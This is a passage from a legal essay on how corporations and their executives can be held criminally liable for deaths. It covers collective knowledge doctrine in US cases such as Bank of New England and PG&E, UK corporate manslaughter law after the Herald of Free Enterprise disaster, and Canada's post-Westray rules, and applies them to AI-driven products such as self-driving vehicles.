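An executive of an AI developer could face a charge of this kind over at least one type of product, software that diagnoses disease. Such software can be a medical device under the federal law Park was convicted of violating, and selling a device that breaks that law's requirements can be a misdemeanour without proof of intent. The executive's crime would be the sale of the device, not the patient's death. A hospital executive is a less obvious defendant, because the hospital uses the device rather than selling it. Prosecutors could bring a similar charge over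 a self-driving car or a yard truck only if the law on that product contained a comparable offence.

Legislators could create one. This would remove the advantage homicide law often gives to people who never ask for test results, because failing to ask is no defence under the *Park* rule. But it could also punish someone who was not seriously at fault, as Justice Stewart worried in his dissent in *Park*. That objection is stronger for machine learning than for the rat-infested warehouse in *Park*, because people know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, while a model may fail in a way that no precaution available at the time would have prevented.

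The objection is much weaker against an offence that covers how the company supervises its system. Executives decide how many monitors to employ, how long their shifts are and whether anyone checks that they are watching. If Arizona had made it an offence to test self-driving cars without adequate supervision, and had applied the *Park* rule to that offence, prosecutors in the Tempe case could have charged whoever had the authority to reverse Uber's move to a single operator, without having to find out who approved it.

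## Pacific Gas and Electric: whether a company knows what no single employee knew

Don Blankenship was told about his mine's violations every day, so prosecutors could show that one person knew all the relevant facts. In many companies no single person does, and prosecutors may then rely on the doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats the company as knowing everything its employees know between them. Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to a case about cash withdrawals from a bank in Massachusetts.

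### The bank and its good customer

On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough went to a branch of the Bank of New England, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Federal rules required the bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. It reported none of these until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. All three people were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

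The crime required willfulness, which here meant knowing about the duty to report and intending to disobey it. The trial judge told jurors to determine the bank's knowledge by adding up what its employees knew. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting rule, B a second and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". Jurors could find intent if some employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an institution had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To judge indifference, they could consider such things as how the bank informed its staff of the law and checked that they followed it.

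The bank argued on appeal that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. Writing for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, Bownes (1987) rejected that argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because companies divide knowledge into compartments, and the sum of those compartments is what the company knows.

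Yet nobody had to combine what different employees knew to show what the bank knew. A memo had told every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both of the head tellers in the case. A former teller testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". If that is true, Murphy had both the knowledge and the intent, and respondeat superior was enough to convict the bank.

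For this reason the case is weak authority for convicting a company that has no guilty employee. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) argue that the First Circuit seems to have relied on Murphy's intent, despite all it wrote about combining employees' knowledge.

Their reading is mostly right, though it doesn't explain everything. Murphy's deliberate choice explains only one of the 31 withdrawals, and the jury acquitted her of helping the bank break the law. Bownes also wrote that jurors could have found flagrant indifference because the staff never even asked whether the withdrawals were reportable. So the jury may have convicted the bank for how it behaved as an institution. Even then, the employees were hardly innocent, since they had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals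 to avoid the reports.

### What PG&E's engineers knew

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, ruptured in San Bruno, near San Francisco. Thelton Henderson, the federal judge who presided over the prosecution that followed, wrote in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* that the fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes.

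PG&E kept the details of its pipes in a database, which engineers used to decide which lines to inspect and how. The database listed the San Bruno pipe as seamless, but the pipe had a long welded seam. Engineers consider that kind of seam more likely to leak or rupture, according to trial testimony reported in Courthouse News' *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast*.

Some employees knew that the database was unreliable. Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say* quotes a March 2009 email in which an engineer wrote that there were "a ton of errors" for three lines, including the one that later exploded. Another employee wrote in December 2009 that engineers had to "trust something" and often relied on the database after checking only the thickness of the pipe wall in the field.

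Meanwhile, other employees were raising the pressure. Federal rules let a company run a pipeline installed before 1971 at the highest pressure it had reached in the previous five years, without a pressure test. PG&E therefore raised the pressure in old lines to the maximum every five years to keep the right to run them at that level. In 2008 a senior engineer arranged to run the San Bruno line, which normally ran at 375 pounds per square inch, at 400 for two hours. When prosecutors asked, he said he had not looked into manufacturing or construction threats on the line, or into its missing leak-repair records.

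If the pressure even slightly exceeded the maximum during one of these exercises, the law required PG&E to treat the line as high-risk and assess it properly. PG&E's written practice required this only if the pressure exceeded the maximum by more than 10 percent. The company kept using cheaper surveys for corrosion on the outside of the pipe, which would not show whether a seam was about to fail.

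Employees in different jobs thus knew about the bad data, the pressure and the choice of inspection. But some employees knew of the danger themselves. An engineer who knows that a line's records are full of errors, and that colleagues rely on them, already knows much of what matters.

### Two instructions on willfulness

A grand jury indicted PG&E in April 2014 and expanded the charges that July to 28 counts, one of them for obstructing the NTSB's investigation of the explosion. Henderson later dismissed duplicate charges in his *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Multiplicity*, and twelve counts remained when the jury reached its verdict. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

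The pipeline counts required proof that PG&E had broken safety rules knowingly and willfully. The prosecutor had told the grand jurors that they could charge the company based on the actions of all its employees, without finding a single employee whose guilt they could attribute to the company. PG&E asked Judge Henderson to throw out the indictment because of this instruction. Its lawyer argued at an October 2015 hearing that collective knowledge could not prove a specific intent to break the law, Courthouse News reported.

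Henderson let the charges stand that December. As Nyquist and colleagues recount, he did not think the prosecution was trying to establish guilt by combining facts that were harmless on their own. PG&E had a legal duty to follow the pipeline rules, and if its employees knew about the duty and disregarded it, a grand jury could find that the company had willfully disregarded it. He relied on *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, a 1974 case in which a trucking company's employees collectively knew that it was breaking driver-safety rules and the company did nothing.

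*Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) treats this as a ruling for collective intent, the idea that a company can intend something that none of its employees intended. Nyquist and colleagues think it was much narrower. The older cases Henderson followed all involved a duty imposed by regulation, a definition of willfulness that included plain indifference, and facts that suggested deliberate disregard rather than an honest mistake. The standard he applied also favored the prosecution, because a judge can dismiss an indictment for an error in the grand jury proceedings only if the error prejudiced the defendant.

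The judge's instructions to the trial jury matter more, but accounts of them conflict. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote soon after the verdict in *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* that jurors could infer willfulness from the company's legal duty. He called it the first contested case in decades in which a company was convicted of a knowing and willful crime on a theory of collective intent. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the final instruction said that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is probably the correct one, because they cite the instruction by number and date, and Solow's description sounds more like the 2015 ruling. Solow also says jurors could combine what different employees knew, which is compatible with Nyquist and colleagues' account.

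If so, San Bruno has the same weakness as the bank case. A court strongly approved of collective knowledge, but the conviction then rested, at least on paper, on an employee with a guilty mind. In San Bruno, though, nobody ever had to name that employee.

### The verdict and the sentence

The jury returned its verdict on 9 August 2016.

| Charge | Counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing the NTSB's investigation | 1 | Guilty |
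| Failing to gather and integrate data about pipelines | 1 | Guilty |
| Failing to identify and evaluate threats to pipelines | 1 | Guilty |
| Leaving potential threats out of assessment plans | 1 | Guilty |
| Failing to treat over-pressured lines as high-risk | 2 | Guilty |
| Record-keeping violations | 6 | Not guilty |

The obstruction count concerned the 10 percent rule. PG&E had given investigators the document that set out the rule, then wrote to say the document was an unapproved draft sent by mistake. Prosecutors showed that the company had followed the rule from 2009 until April 2011.

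This pattern of verdicts fits an instruction that required one willful employee. Recordkeeping failures build up over decades and involve many people, and some of the missing files in this case dated from the 1970s and 1980s, so it would be difficult to find one person who had willfully kept them badly. But somebody has to decide that a line that has exceeded its maximum pressure doesn't need a proper test. The jurors gave no reasons, so this explanation is partly guesswork, though San Bruno's mayor, Jim Ruane, drew a similar conclusion from the evidence. He told Courthouse News that it showed certain employees deciding to ignore the excess pressure, and that he was disappointed none of them was prosecuted.

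In *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, US Attorney Brian Stretch said that the verdict reflected only "the choices and priorities set at the top" and cast no doubt on the work of employees in the field. This differs from Tempe and Deepwater Horizon, where prosecutors charged the people in the field, although Stretch had not charged anyone at the top.

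The trial was also not about the eight deaths. Henderson had barred prosecutors from making the cause of the explosion an issue, because none of the charged crimes involved causing it. PG&E (2016) pointed out after the verdict that nobody had brought charges over the explosion itself.

PG&E had faced a fine of up to $562 million under a law that bases fines on gains and losses, the same law that produced BP's large environmental fines. PG&E's lawyers had warned that working out the amount would mean "hundreds of mini-trials". About a week before the verdict, prosecutors stopped pursuing the larger fine without explanation. That left a maximum of $500,000 a count, or $6 million for all twelve counts and $3 million for the six on which the jury convicted.

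In January 2017 Henderson imposed the full $3 million fine and five years' probation, the longest term available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) barred PG&E from passing the fine on to its customers and required it to accept an outside monitor for its compliance programme. PG&E also had to spend up to $3 million telling the public about its crimes, through two full-page newspaper advertisements and an estimated 12,500 television commercials. Its staff had to do 10,000 hours of community service, including at least 2,000 by senior people, which was the closest the sentence came to punishing anyone who had run the company.

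### The Camp Fire

The first condition of PG&E's probation was that it commit no further crime. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, but prosecutors did not charge any individual.

The federal court supervising PG&E's probation had already been asking about the fire. PG&E's *Response to Follow-up Questions re CPUC Report on Camp Fire* (2019) answered questions about wear, the loss of metal as one part slides against another, on the hooks that hold up its transmission lines. This wear is slow, so the person who last inspected a hook, the person who set the inspection schedule and the person who decided when to replace old lines may never have worked at the company at the same time, and each may have seen nothing alarming.

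In California, involuntary manslaughter usually requires criminal negligence, so prosecutors did not need to show that anyone knew the hook was about to break. Because PG&E pleaded guilty, they also did not need to show a jury whose negligence it was. BP's plea over Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, identified two employees and a misread test. The Camp Fire case shows that a company may admit to 84 deaths when no individual is charged alongside it, but not whether a court would have convicted PG&E on that basis if the company had contested the charges.

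### Why courts add up knowledge but not intent

Nyquist and colleagues use an example to distinguish collective knowledge from collective intent. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. Employee B knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. Under collective knowledge, the company knows about the certificate and the facts that make it false. Under collective intent, the company would also have lied, even though A was honest and B said nothing to the agency.

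Most courts have refused to take the second step, from collective knowledge to collective intent. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in *LBS Bank* (1990) that employees' knowledge can be added together but their specific intent cannot. In *Saba* (1996), an appeals court cited the Bank of New England case itself for the view that willfulness depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Crudo and Schalkwyk suggest that courts treat the two differently because knowledge is a matter of quantity, so several people can each supply part of it, while intent is a matter of quality, so innocent purposes can't be combined into a guilty one.

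Solow finds the same approach in a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors it could have caught by checking its earlier stories. The Supreme Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the newspaper "knew" the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing it.

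The strongest rejection came in *Science Applications International* (2010), a civil case about whether a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money. The trial judge had told jurors to treat what the employees knew as if it were "combined into one collective pool of information" (quoted in Halabi, 2016, *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*). The federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., held that this was wrong even for a claim that depended on knowledge. The law required at least deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, and the instruction let the government prove this by combining what employees innocently knew, even though they might never have met.

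Halabi thinks that court was mistaken because large companies choose how information travels through them, and those under competitive pressure choose structures that save money, even if bad news gets lost. Halabi's example is the Ford Pinto. The project manager judged every decision by whether the car would weigh under 2,000 pounds and sell for about $2,000, so his subordinates learned to apply those two tests themselves and stopped referring decisions to him. On this view, a company that argues it can be liable only if one employee knew all the facts is asking to benefit from its own poor handling of information.

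The argument is a good reason to make companies pay compensation, and perhaps to create a specific offence of failing to pass on safety information. It is less convincing as an account of guilt, because adding up what employees knew doesn't distinguish a firm that lost bad news because its managers preferred not to hear it from one that lost it because it has 20,000 employees.

Courts treat a company differently when they have evidence that it deliberately kept itself ignorant. The *Science Applications* court said that a contractor whose structure prevented it from learning the truth might have acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Another appeals court refused to require that the employee who signs a false certificate be the one who knows it is false, because companies would then set up separate certifying offices staffed by people who knew nothing. In a 1986 criminal tax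 case, judges worried about a firm having an innocent employee sign its false returns. Solow argues that these situations need no special doctrine, since anyone who designs such an arrangement to keep the company ignorant has an ordinary guilty mind. That purpose is hard to prove, because people rarely put in writing that, for example, they moved incident reports to another building so that the engineers would stop reading them.

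### The Justice Department steps back

Federal prosecutors now say they will mostly avoid cases against companies that rest on knowledge spread among employees. Under guidelines issued in June 2025 for foreign bribery cases, they were not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In *Head of Justice Department’s Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, Galeotti described this as focusing on individuals' misconduct "rather than collective knowledge theories".

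In December 2025 he applied the point to white-collar cases in general. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA, White Collar Enforcement* (2025), he suggested it may be improper to charge an organisation on the basis of knowledge spread across many employees, or to extract a settlement by threatening to put only the company on trial. The next day Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche listed five principles for such cases. The first was to hold individuals accountable for misconduct that the law can attribute to the organisation.

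In March 2026, Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, welcomed the statements but doubted that they would change much, because courts had already kept the doctrine narrow and Galeotti had allowed for exceptions. They warned that prosecutors might instead argue that a company's own policies show its guilty mind. This theory resembles systems intentionality, which an Australian court has adopted.

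The change may matter more outside court, because most corporate cases end in a settlement, and a company deciding whether to settle has to consider theories that a judge might reject. The San Bruno case would also be harder to bring under these principles, since prosecutors put only PG&E on trial.

The practical effect is limited for deaths, though, because state prosecutors bring most homicide cases and do not answer to the Justice Department. Massachusetts courts, for instance, still let juries combine what different employees knew when a crime requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness.

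Tying a company's guilt to an individual's can also be awkward, because it gives a prosecutor who wants to charge the company a reason to build the case around the person against whom the evidence is strongest. That person is sometimes an executive, but is often someone like Robert Kaluza or Donald Vidrine, who was on site and made an identifiable mistake.

### Three employees at the depot

The yard-truck case can show how much a company's liability depends on the wording of the crime. Suppose this time that the logistics company writes its own software, so everyone involved works for one employer. Each of three employees knows one fact and makes one false assumption.

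| Employee | Knows | Wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The software fails to detect one crouching person in 40 | Nobody is on foot in the yard when the trucks are running |
| Depot manager | Ten times a week, a mechanic is crouching behind a truck as it starts to reverse | The software detects everyone |
| Trainer | Monitors are looking elsewhere a fifth of the time | The software rarely needs a human to step in |

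None of these facts is very frightening alone, but together they mean that, if the two failures are unrelated, a truck will reverse toward an undetected mechanic with nobody watching in about one of every 200 encounters (1/40 × 1/5). At ten encounters a week, that is one collision roughly every 20 weeks. In the fourth month, a truck kills a mechanic.

Some offences require knowledge, such as operating a driverless vehicle while knowing that it cannot reliably detect people in its path and that nobody is reliably watching. If a company's employees knew both facts between them, but no single employee knew both, a court that follows the Bank of New England instruction would find the company guilty. A Massachusetts court probably would too. A court persuaded by *Science Applications* would acquit.

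The better argument for acquittal is that nobody at the depot did the multiplication. Collective knowledge gives the company three facts, but the danger has to be inferred from them. The court in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* said that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single person had all the information and so grasped "its full import". That goes beyond adding up what employees knew, because it credits the company with a conclusion that none of them reached. The offence here avoids the problem because it requires knowledge only of the separate facts, but a charge of murder would not. Murder by knowledge requires practical certainty of a death, and one chance in 200 on each occasion is far short of that.

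Now suppose that the offence is willfully breaking a regulation that requires operators to check known software faults against conditions on each site. The company has broken the rule, since nobody made the check. But it would be acquitted under the final San Bruno instruction, as Nyquist and colleagues report it, because no employee chose to disobey. The 2015 ruling doesn't help the prosecution much, because these three employees were mistaken rather than indifferent.

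Small changes to the facts would reverse that result. If the engineer had emailed the manager about crouching people, and the manager had ignored the message to keep the trucks moving, the law would attribute the manager's willfulness to the company. The company would also be guilty if a director had ordered that fault reports go only to the legal department so that no depot could be accused of having seen them.

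Negligence is different because it does not depend on what anyone knew. The prosecution can argue, correctly, that a reasonable operator would have brought the three facts together before letting a truck reverse near people. The mechanic's family would almost certainly win a civil claim. In a criminal trial under respondeat superior, however, prosecutors must still find one employee whose own carelessness was gross. That could be the engineer, who released software with a known fault without asking who would be in the yard, but a jury might well call that an ordinary mistake.

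A stronger candidate is whoever approved the night operation without making anybody responsible for comparing the software's faults with the conditions at the depot. If the company had such a person, a jury could reasonably convict both that person and the company. If the decision came out of a series of meetings in which everyone thought someone else had checked, the company would probably escape conviction, even though its carelessness was worse. Some countries have statutes that let a jury add together the conduct of several employees, and under those the company would be guilty. If the engineer worked for a separate developer, as in the original story, each company would have known only some of the relevant facts, even with all its employees' knowledge added together.

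## The Herald of Free Enterprise and the Westray mine: new laws on corporate killing

If each employee in the yard-truck case makes an ordinary mistake, the company may escape conviction, however dangerous the mistakes are together. English courts reached that result after the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987. Canadian prosecutors won no convictions for the deaths in the 1992 explosion at the Westray coal mine. Both countries then passed laws that let a jury consider what many people in a company did, but both also require some fault among its senior people.

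### A ferry with its doors open

The Herald carried vehicles between Dover and Zeebrugge in Belgium. Vehicles drove on through doors in the bow, which the crew had to close before the ship left harbour. On 6 March 1987 Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun who was meant to close them, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last man on the car deck, but he left the doors open because closing them had never been one of his duties. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was supposed to make sure the doors were closed, but he went to the bridge after seeing someone he thought was Stanley coming to close them.

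The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the ship's orders he was to assume everything was ready unless somebody reported a problem, so he would hear nothing whether the doors were closed or the man responsible for closing them was asleep. Water poured onto the car deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour. The official record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the deaths at 193, five more than the inquiry had confirmed when it reported in September 1987.

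One of the company's sister ships had already left Dover with its doors open in October 1983, because its assistant bosun had fallen asleep. In 1985 a captain asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. One manager replied by asking whether captains needed an indicator to tell them if the crewman was awake and sober. Other captains repeated the request without success. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

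Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed Stanley, Sabel and Lewry. He also found that the directors had not understood their responsibility for running the ships safely, and that the company was sloppy from top to bottom.

### Why the manslaughter case collapsed

The first argument about adding these failings together came at the inquest, where the coroner ruled that a company could not commit manslaughter and that he could not combine several people's faults to make it guilty. Bereaved relatives challenged him in the High Court in *R v HM Coroner for East Kent, ex parte Spooner* (1987). Lord Justice Bingham was prepared to accept that a company could commit manslaughter, but he agreed that the faults could not be combined. He reasoned that evidence against one person cannot strengthen the case against another, and that the case against a company has to show that the company itself was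 guilty.

The inquest jury still returned verdicts of unlawful killing. Prosecutors, who had earlier decided against manslaughter charges, then asked the police to investigate. In June 1989 they charged the ferry company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from Stanley up to directors. The company argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter. The trial judge, Sir Michael Turner, disagreed, although there was no record of an English court convicting a company of it.

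The trial ended in October 1990 without a verdict on the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that Turner told the jury there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven individuals, including Lewry. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, Sabel and Stanley. So the judge thought there was a case only against the two people whose job had been to deal with the doors.

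The case against the managers failed because prosecutors could not prove that the risk was obvious. Manslaughter law then required them to show that a reasonably careful person in each defendant's position would have seen an obvious risk of the ship sailing with its doors open, and ferry captains testified that this had not occurred to them. The company had to be acquitted too, because no manager senior enough to count as its directing mind was found guilty and the law did not allow lesser faults to be added together. This was lenient, given that one of the company's ships had sailed with its doors open in 1983. The risk may have seemed remote to the company's captains partly because managers had done so little to tell them about it.

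The Law Gazette explained that a company could not be guilty if several directors each held only "a few jigsaw pieces" of an obvious risk. It contrasted the Herald with OLL Ltd, an activity centre whose pupils drowned while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993. Only two people, Peter Kite and Joseph Stoddart, had managerial control of OLL, and former instructors had warned Kite in writing about safety. In 1994 a jury convicted Kite and OLL of manslaughter, making OLL the first English company convicted of that offence.

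### The train with one driver

The rule against combining faults remained in force after a second disaster, which resembles the Tempe crash more closely than the Herald disaster does. On 19 September 1997 a Great Western high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The system that warned the driver about signals was not working, and a second system, which could apply the brakes if he ignored them, was switched off. The driver was alone in the cab and had been packing his bag when he should have been watching for signals.

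Prosecutors charged the train company with seven counts of manslaughter, arguing that it should never have run the train in that condition with one man in the cab. In June 1999 Mr Justice Scott Baker ruled that the company could be guilty only if an individual who counted as its directing mind was guilty too. The company instead admitted a health and safety offence, and he fined it £1.5 million.

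The government's chief legal adviser then asked the Court of Appeal to settle two questions of law, in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999*. In its judgment, published by BAILII, the court held that a jury can convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter without evidence of their state of mind. It also held that a company cannot be guilty of that crime without evidence that an identified human being is guilty of it.

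The two answers are hard to reconcile. If the crime depends on how far conduct fell below a proper standard, and not on what anyone was thinking, a jury could in principle measure the company's conduct directly, without attributing anyone's state of mind to it. The decision is better defended on constitutional grounds, because the Law Commission had already proposed a new offence and the judges thought that Parliament should make a change of this size.

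### What the 2007 Act requires

Parliament made the change in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation. The way senior management organised those activities must also be "a substantial element" in the breach.

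Senior management includes more than the board. It covers anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, meaning more than a trivial part but less than the whole. In a large company, this might include a regional manager if the region is big enough, according to the CPS guidance.

Prosecutors no longer need a guilty individual to convict a company. Under the CPS guidance, they can add together the failings of several people, and the senior managers' own failings need not be gross as long as the organisation's failings as a whole are. They also don't have to prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, as they would against a person, because a company cannot foresee anything. A company therefore can't use the defence that helped the ferry managers and the optometrist in *Rose*, though what individuals could have foreseen is still evidence of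 how bad the breach was.

Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, how seriously, and how much risk of death this created. They may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged or tolerated such failures. The manager's joke about the indicator light would be evidence of an attitude, and the order that captains should assume all was well if they heard nothing was a system.

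The ferry company would probably have been guilty under this Act, because its managers had refused to fit the light and its directors had given nobody clear responsibility for safety. It could have argued that other operators ran their ships similarly, but that defence is weak because it already knew an assistant bosun might sleep through a departure.

The senior management test was a compromise. The law firm Michelmores explains that the Law Commission had wanted the offence to cover management failures at any level, and that Parliament added the test later. The test protects a national company from being convicted of homicide over one badly run site. It also gives the company an incentive to leave safety decisions to people at the site.

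Individuals cannot be convicted under the Act, even for helping a company to commit corporate manslaughter. To punish a director, prosecutors have to prove that the director committed an ordinary offence. A convicted company is fined, and the court can also order it to correct its failings and publicise its conviction.

### The firms that courts have convicted

The first company convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees. It was convicted in 2011 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist, and was fined £385,000. In another early case, Lion Steel admitted the offence after a worker fell through a roof. Judge Gilbart, who sentenced the company, said it was not a large firm. Prosecutors had also charged three of its directors with manslaughter, but none was convicted of that charge.

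Wood, Sanderson and Leeman, of the law firm Kingsley Napley, list more recent cases in *Corporate Manslaughter: Enforcement Trends and Penalties* (2026).

| Company and year of sentence | What happened | Fine for corporate manslaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfeeds, 2022 | Two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed | £2 million |
| FDS Waste Services, 2023 | A reversing wheeled loader hit an employee | £640,000 |
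| Ward Recycling, 2024 | A loading shovel hit an agency worker | £1.75 million |
| Stonehurst Estates, 2024 | A building collapsed on a labourer during renovation | £450,000 |
| Cotswold Rainwater Services, 2026 | A guttering engineer was electrocuted | £450,000 |

UK Athletics, the sport's national governing body, has also pleaded guilty over the 2017 death of the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei. But these defendants still include no railway company, airline or large manufacturer, although cases like the Herald and Southall were a large part of the reason for the Act. Roper, in an academic study, says the Act widened liability significantly "at least in theory" and has attracted widespread criticism.

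The senior management test explains some of this. The managing director of a firm with eight employees may have sent the worker into the trench, but at a company with 20,000, a safety decision passes through several layers of managers. Prosecutors must still show that senior managers contributed substantially to the failure on site. Under CPS guidance, a one-off failure by senior managers may not be enough.

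Prosecutors also have an easier charge to prove. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, an employer commits an offence by exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone is harmed, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Great Western's £1.5 million fine was for such an offence. A large company with good lawyers might well admit this charge but contest manslaughter. Small firms may also account for many of the deaths in trades such as construction and waste, so the pattern may not be due entirely to the manslaughter Act.

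Two failed prosecutions of other organisations show how hard the remaining elements are to prove. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells was the first NHS trust to face the charge. Longfield and Moore (2016), in *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies*, report that the judge found no case to answer and directed the jury to acquit both the trust and a doctor. A judge also stopped the case against Wood Treatment over an explosion that killed four workers at its mill in Cheshire. According to Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution*, the Court of Appeal agreed that nobody could rule out a realistic possibility that the explosion had an innocent cause.

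Individuals have been prosecuted as well as companies. A senior manager of Greenfeeds received 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter, and her husband, a director, received 20 months. The director of FDS received a suspended sentence for a health and safety offence. After the death of a 14-month-old child at Fairytales Day Nursery, the nursery admitted corporate manslaughter, and one of its workers received three years and four months in prison.

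### What section 250 adds

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, which provides another way to convict a company over a death. Its definition of a senior manager closely follows the 2007 Act's definition of senior management. However, section 250 requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, whereas the 2007 Act requires only that senior management contributed to the company's breach.

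Section 250 therefore does not allow different people's faults to be added together. It would have been of little use against the ferry company, since the judge found too little evidence to convict any of its managers. It is more useful where one powerful person makes a terrible decision but the company is too big for that person to count as its directing mind. In Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), Seelig and Bacon describe a fraud case against Barclays in which the High Court held that not even the chief executive and finance director were the bank's directing mind for the deal, because they lacked full authority to make it.

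Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a manager responsible for safety who commits gross negligence manslaughter at work. Prosecutors could attribute the crime to the company without proving that its management arrangements as a whole were grossly deficient. Wood and colleagues read section 250 in the same way.

Section 20 of the 2007 Act complicates this, though neither law firm discusses it. It abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations", and Parliament did not repeal it in 2026. A prosecutor would argue that section 250 covers any offence a senior manager commits, with no exception for this one, and that the later statute should prevail. The company would answer that section 250 expressly repealed the earlier rules on economic crime, so Parliament would have expressly repealed section 20 too if it had meant to. Courts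 are also reluctant to let general words in a new statute override a specific rule in an old one. The prosecutor's reading fits the wording of section 250 better, but until a court decides, a careful prosecutor with enough evidence would charge corporate manslaughter too.

The difficulty doesn't arise with other homicide offences, because section 20 covers only manslaughter by gross negligence. Suppose the head of engineering at a small self-driving start-up acts as safety driver during a demonstration for investors, watches their reactions instead of the road, and kills a cyclist. If that amounts to causing death by dangerous driving, the company has probably committed the offence too. It would be much harder to convict the company of corporate manslaughter over a single lapse.

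The limits of "authority" are uncertain. Seelig and Bacon mention a concern raised with Parliament that a company might be guilty because a manager drove dangerously between meetings. The government's explanatory notes say only that the act must be of a type the manager had authority to carry out, or that someone in that position would ordinarily carry out.

Companies have little protection if the section applies. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that good procedures are no defence, and that prosecutors need not show any intended benefit to the company, whereas the US rule of respondeat superior requires them to. Prosecutors generally cannot offer a deferred prosecution agreement outside economic crime, so in a homicide case they would have to go to court or not prosecute at all.

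Prosecutors may often choose not to use section 250. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) noted in July that nobody had brought a case under the similar test for economic crimes, which had been in force since December 2023. Lawyers at a Red Lion Chambers discussion did not expect a large increase in prosecutions, and expected less use of section 250 in health and safety, where other offences already exist. Seelig and Bacon, in the same publication, thought regulatory offences might be among the first that prosecutors pursued under the section.

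The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any charge of corporate manslaughter in England and Wales, but section 250 contains no such condition. A bereaved family could therefore, in principle, bring a private prosecution against a company over a senior manager's manslaughter, although the Director could take over the case and stop it.

### Westray and the Canadian answer

Westray was a new coal mine in Nova Scotia. Methane ignited there early on 9 May 1992, coal dust spread the explosion, and all 26 men underground died. Miners had complained about gas and dust, and only days earlier provincial inspectors had ordered the company to deal with the dust. A public inquiry under Justice Peter Richard blamed managers for neglecting basic safety and the inspectors for failing to make them comply.

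Prosecutors charged the mine's owner and two of its managers, but the first trial ended because the prosecution had failed to disclose evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial, and prosecutors abandoned the case in 1998. The miners' families and union then campaigned for a change in the law, which took effect in 2004.

The result, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code, applies to crimes of negligence and requires the prosecution to show two things. The first is that one of the organisation's representatives committed the offence, or that two or more representatives' combined conduct would have made a single person guilty. The second is that the senior officer responsible for the relevant part of the business departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. If several senior officers share that responsibility, a court can consider their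 failings collectively.

CIPPIC's *When AI Kills*, an opinion piece from a Canadian technology law clinic, explains that the word "representative" includes contractors and agents as well as directors and employees. The piece also describes the different rule in section 22.2 for crimes that require more than negligence. An organisation is guilty of those crimes only if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit the organisation, took part in the offence, directed others to commit it, or knew of it and failed to stop it.

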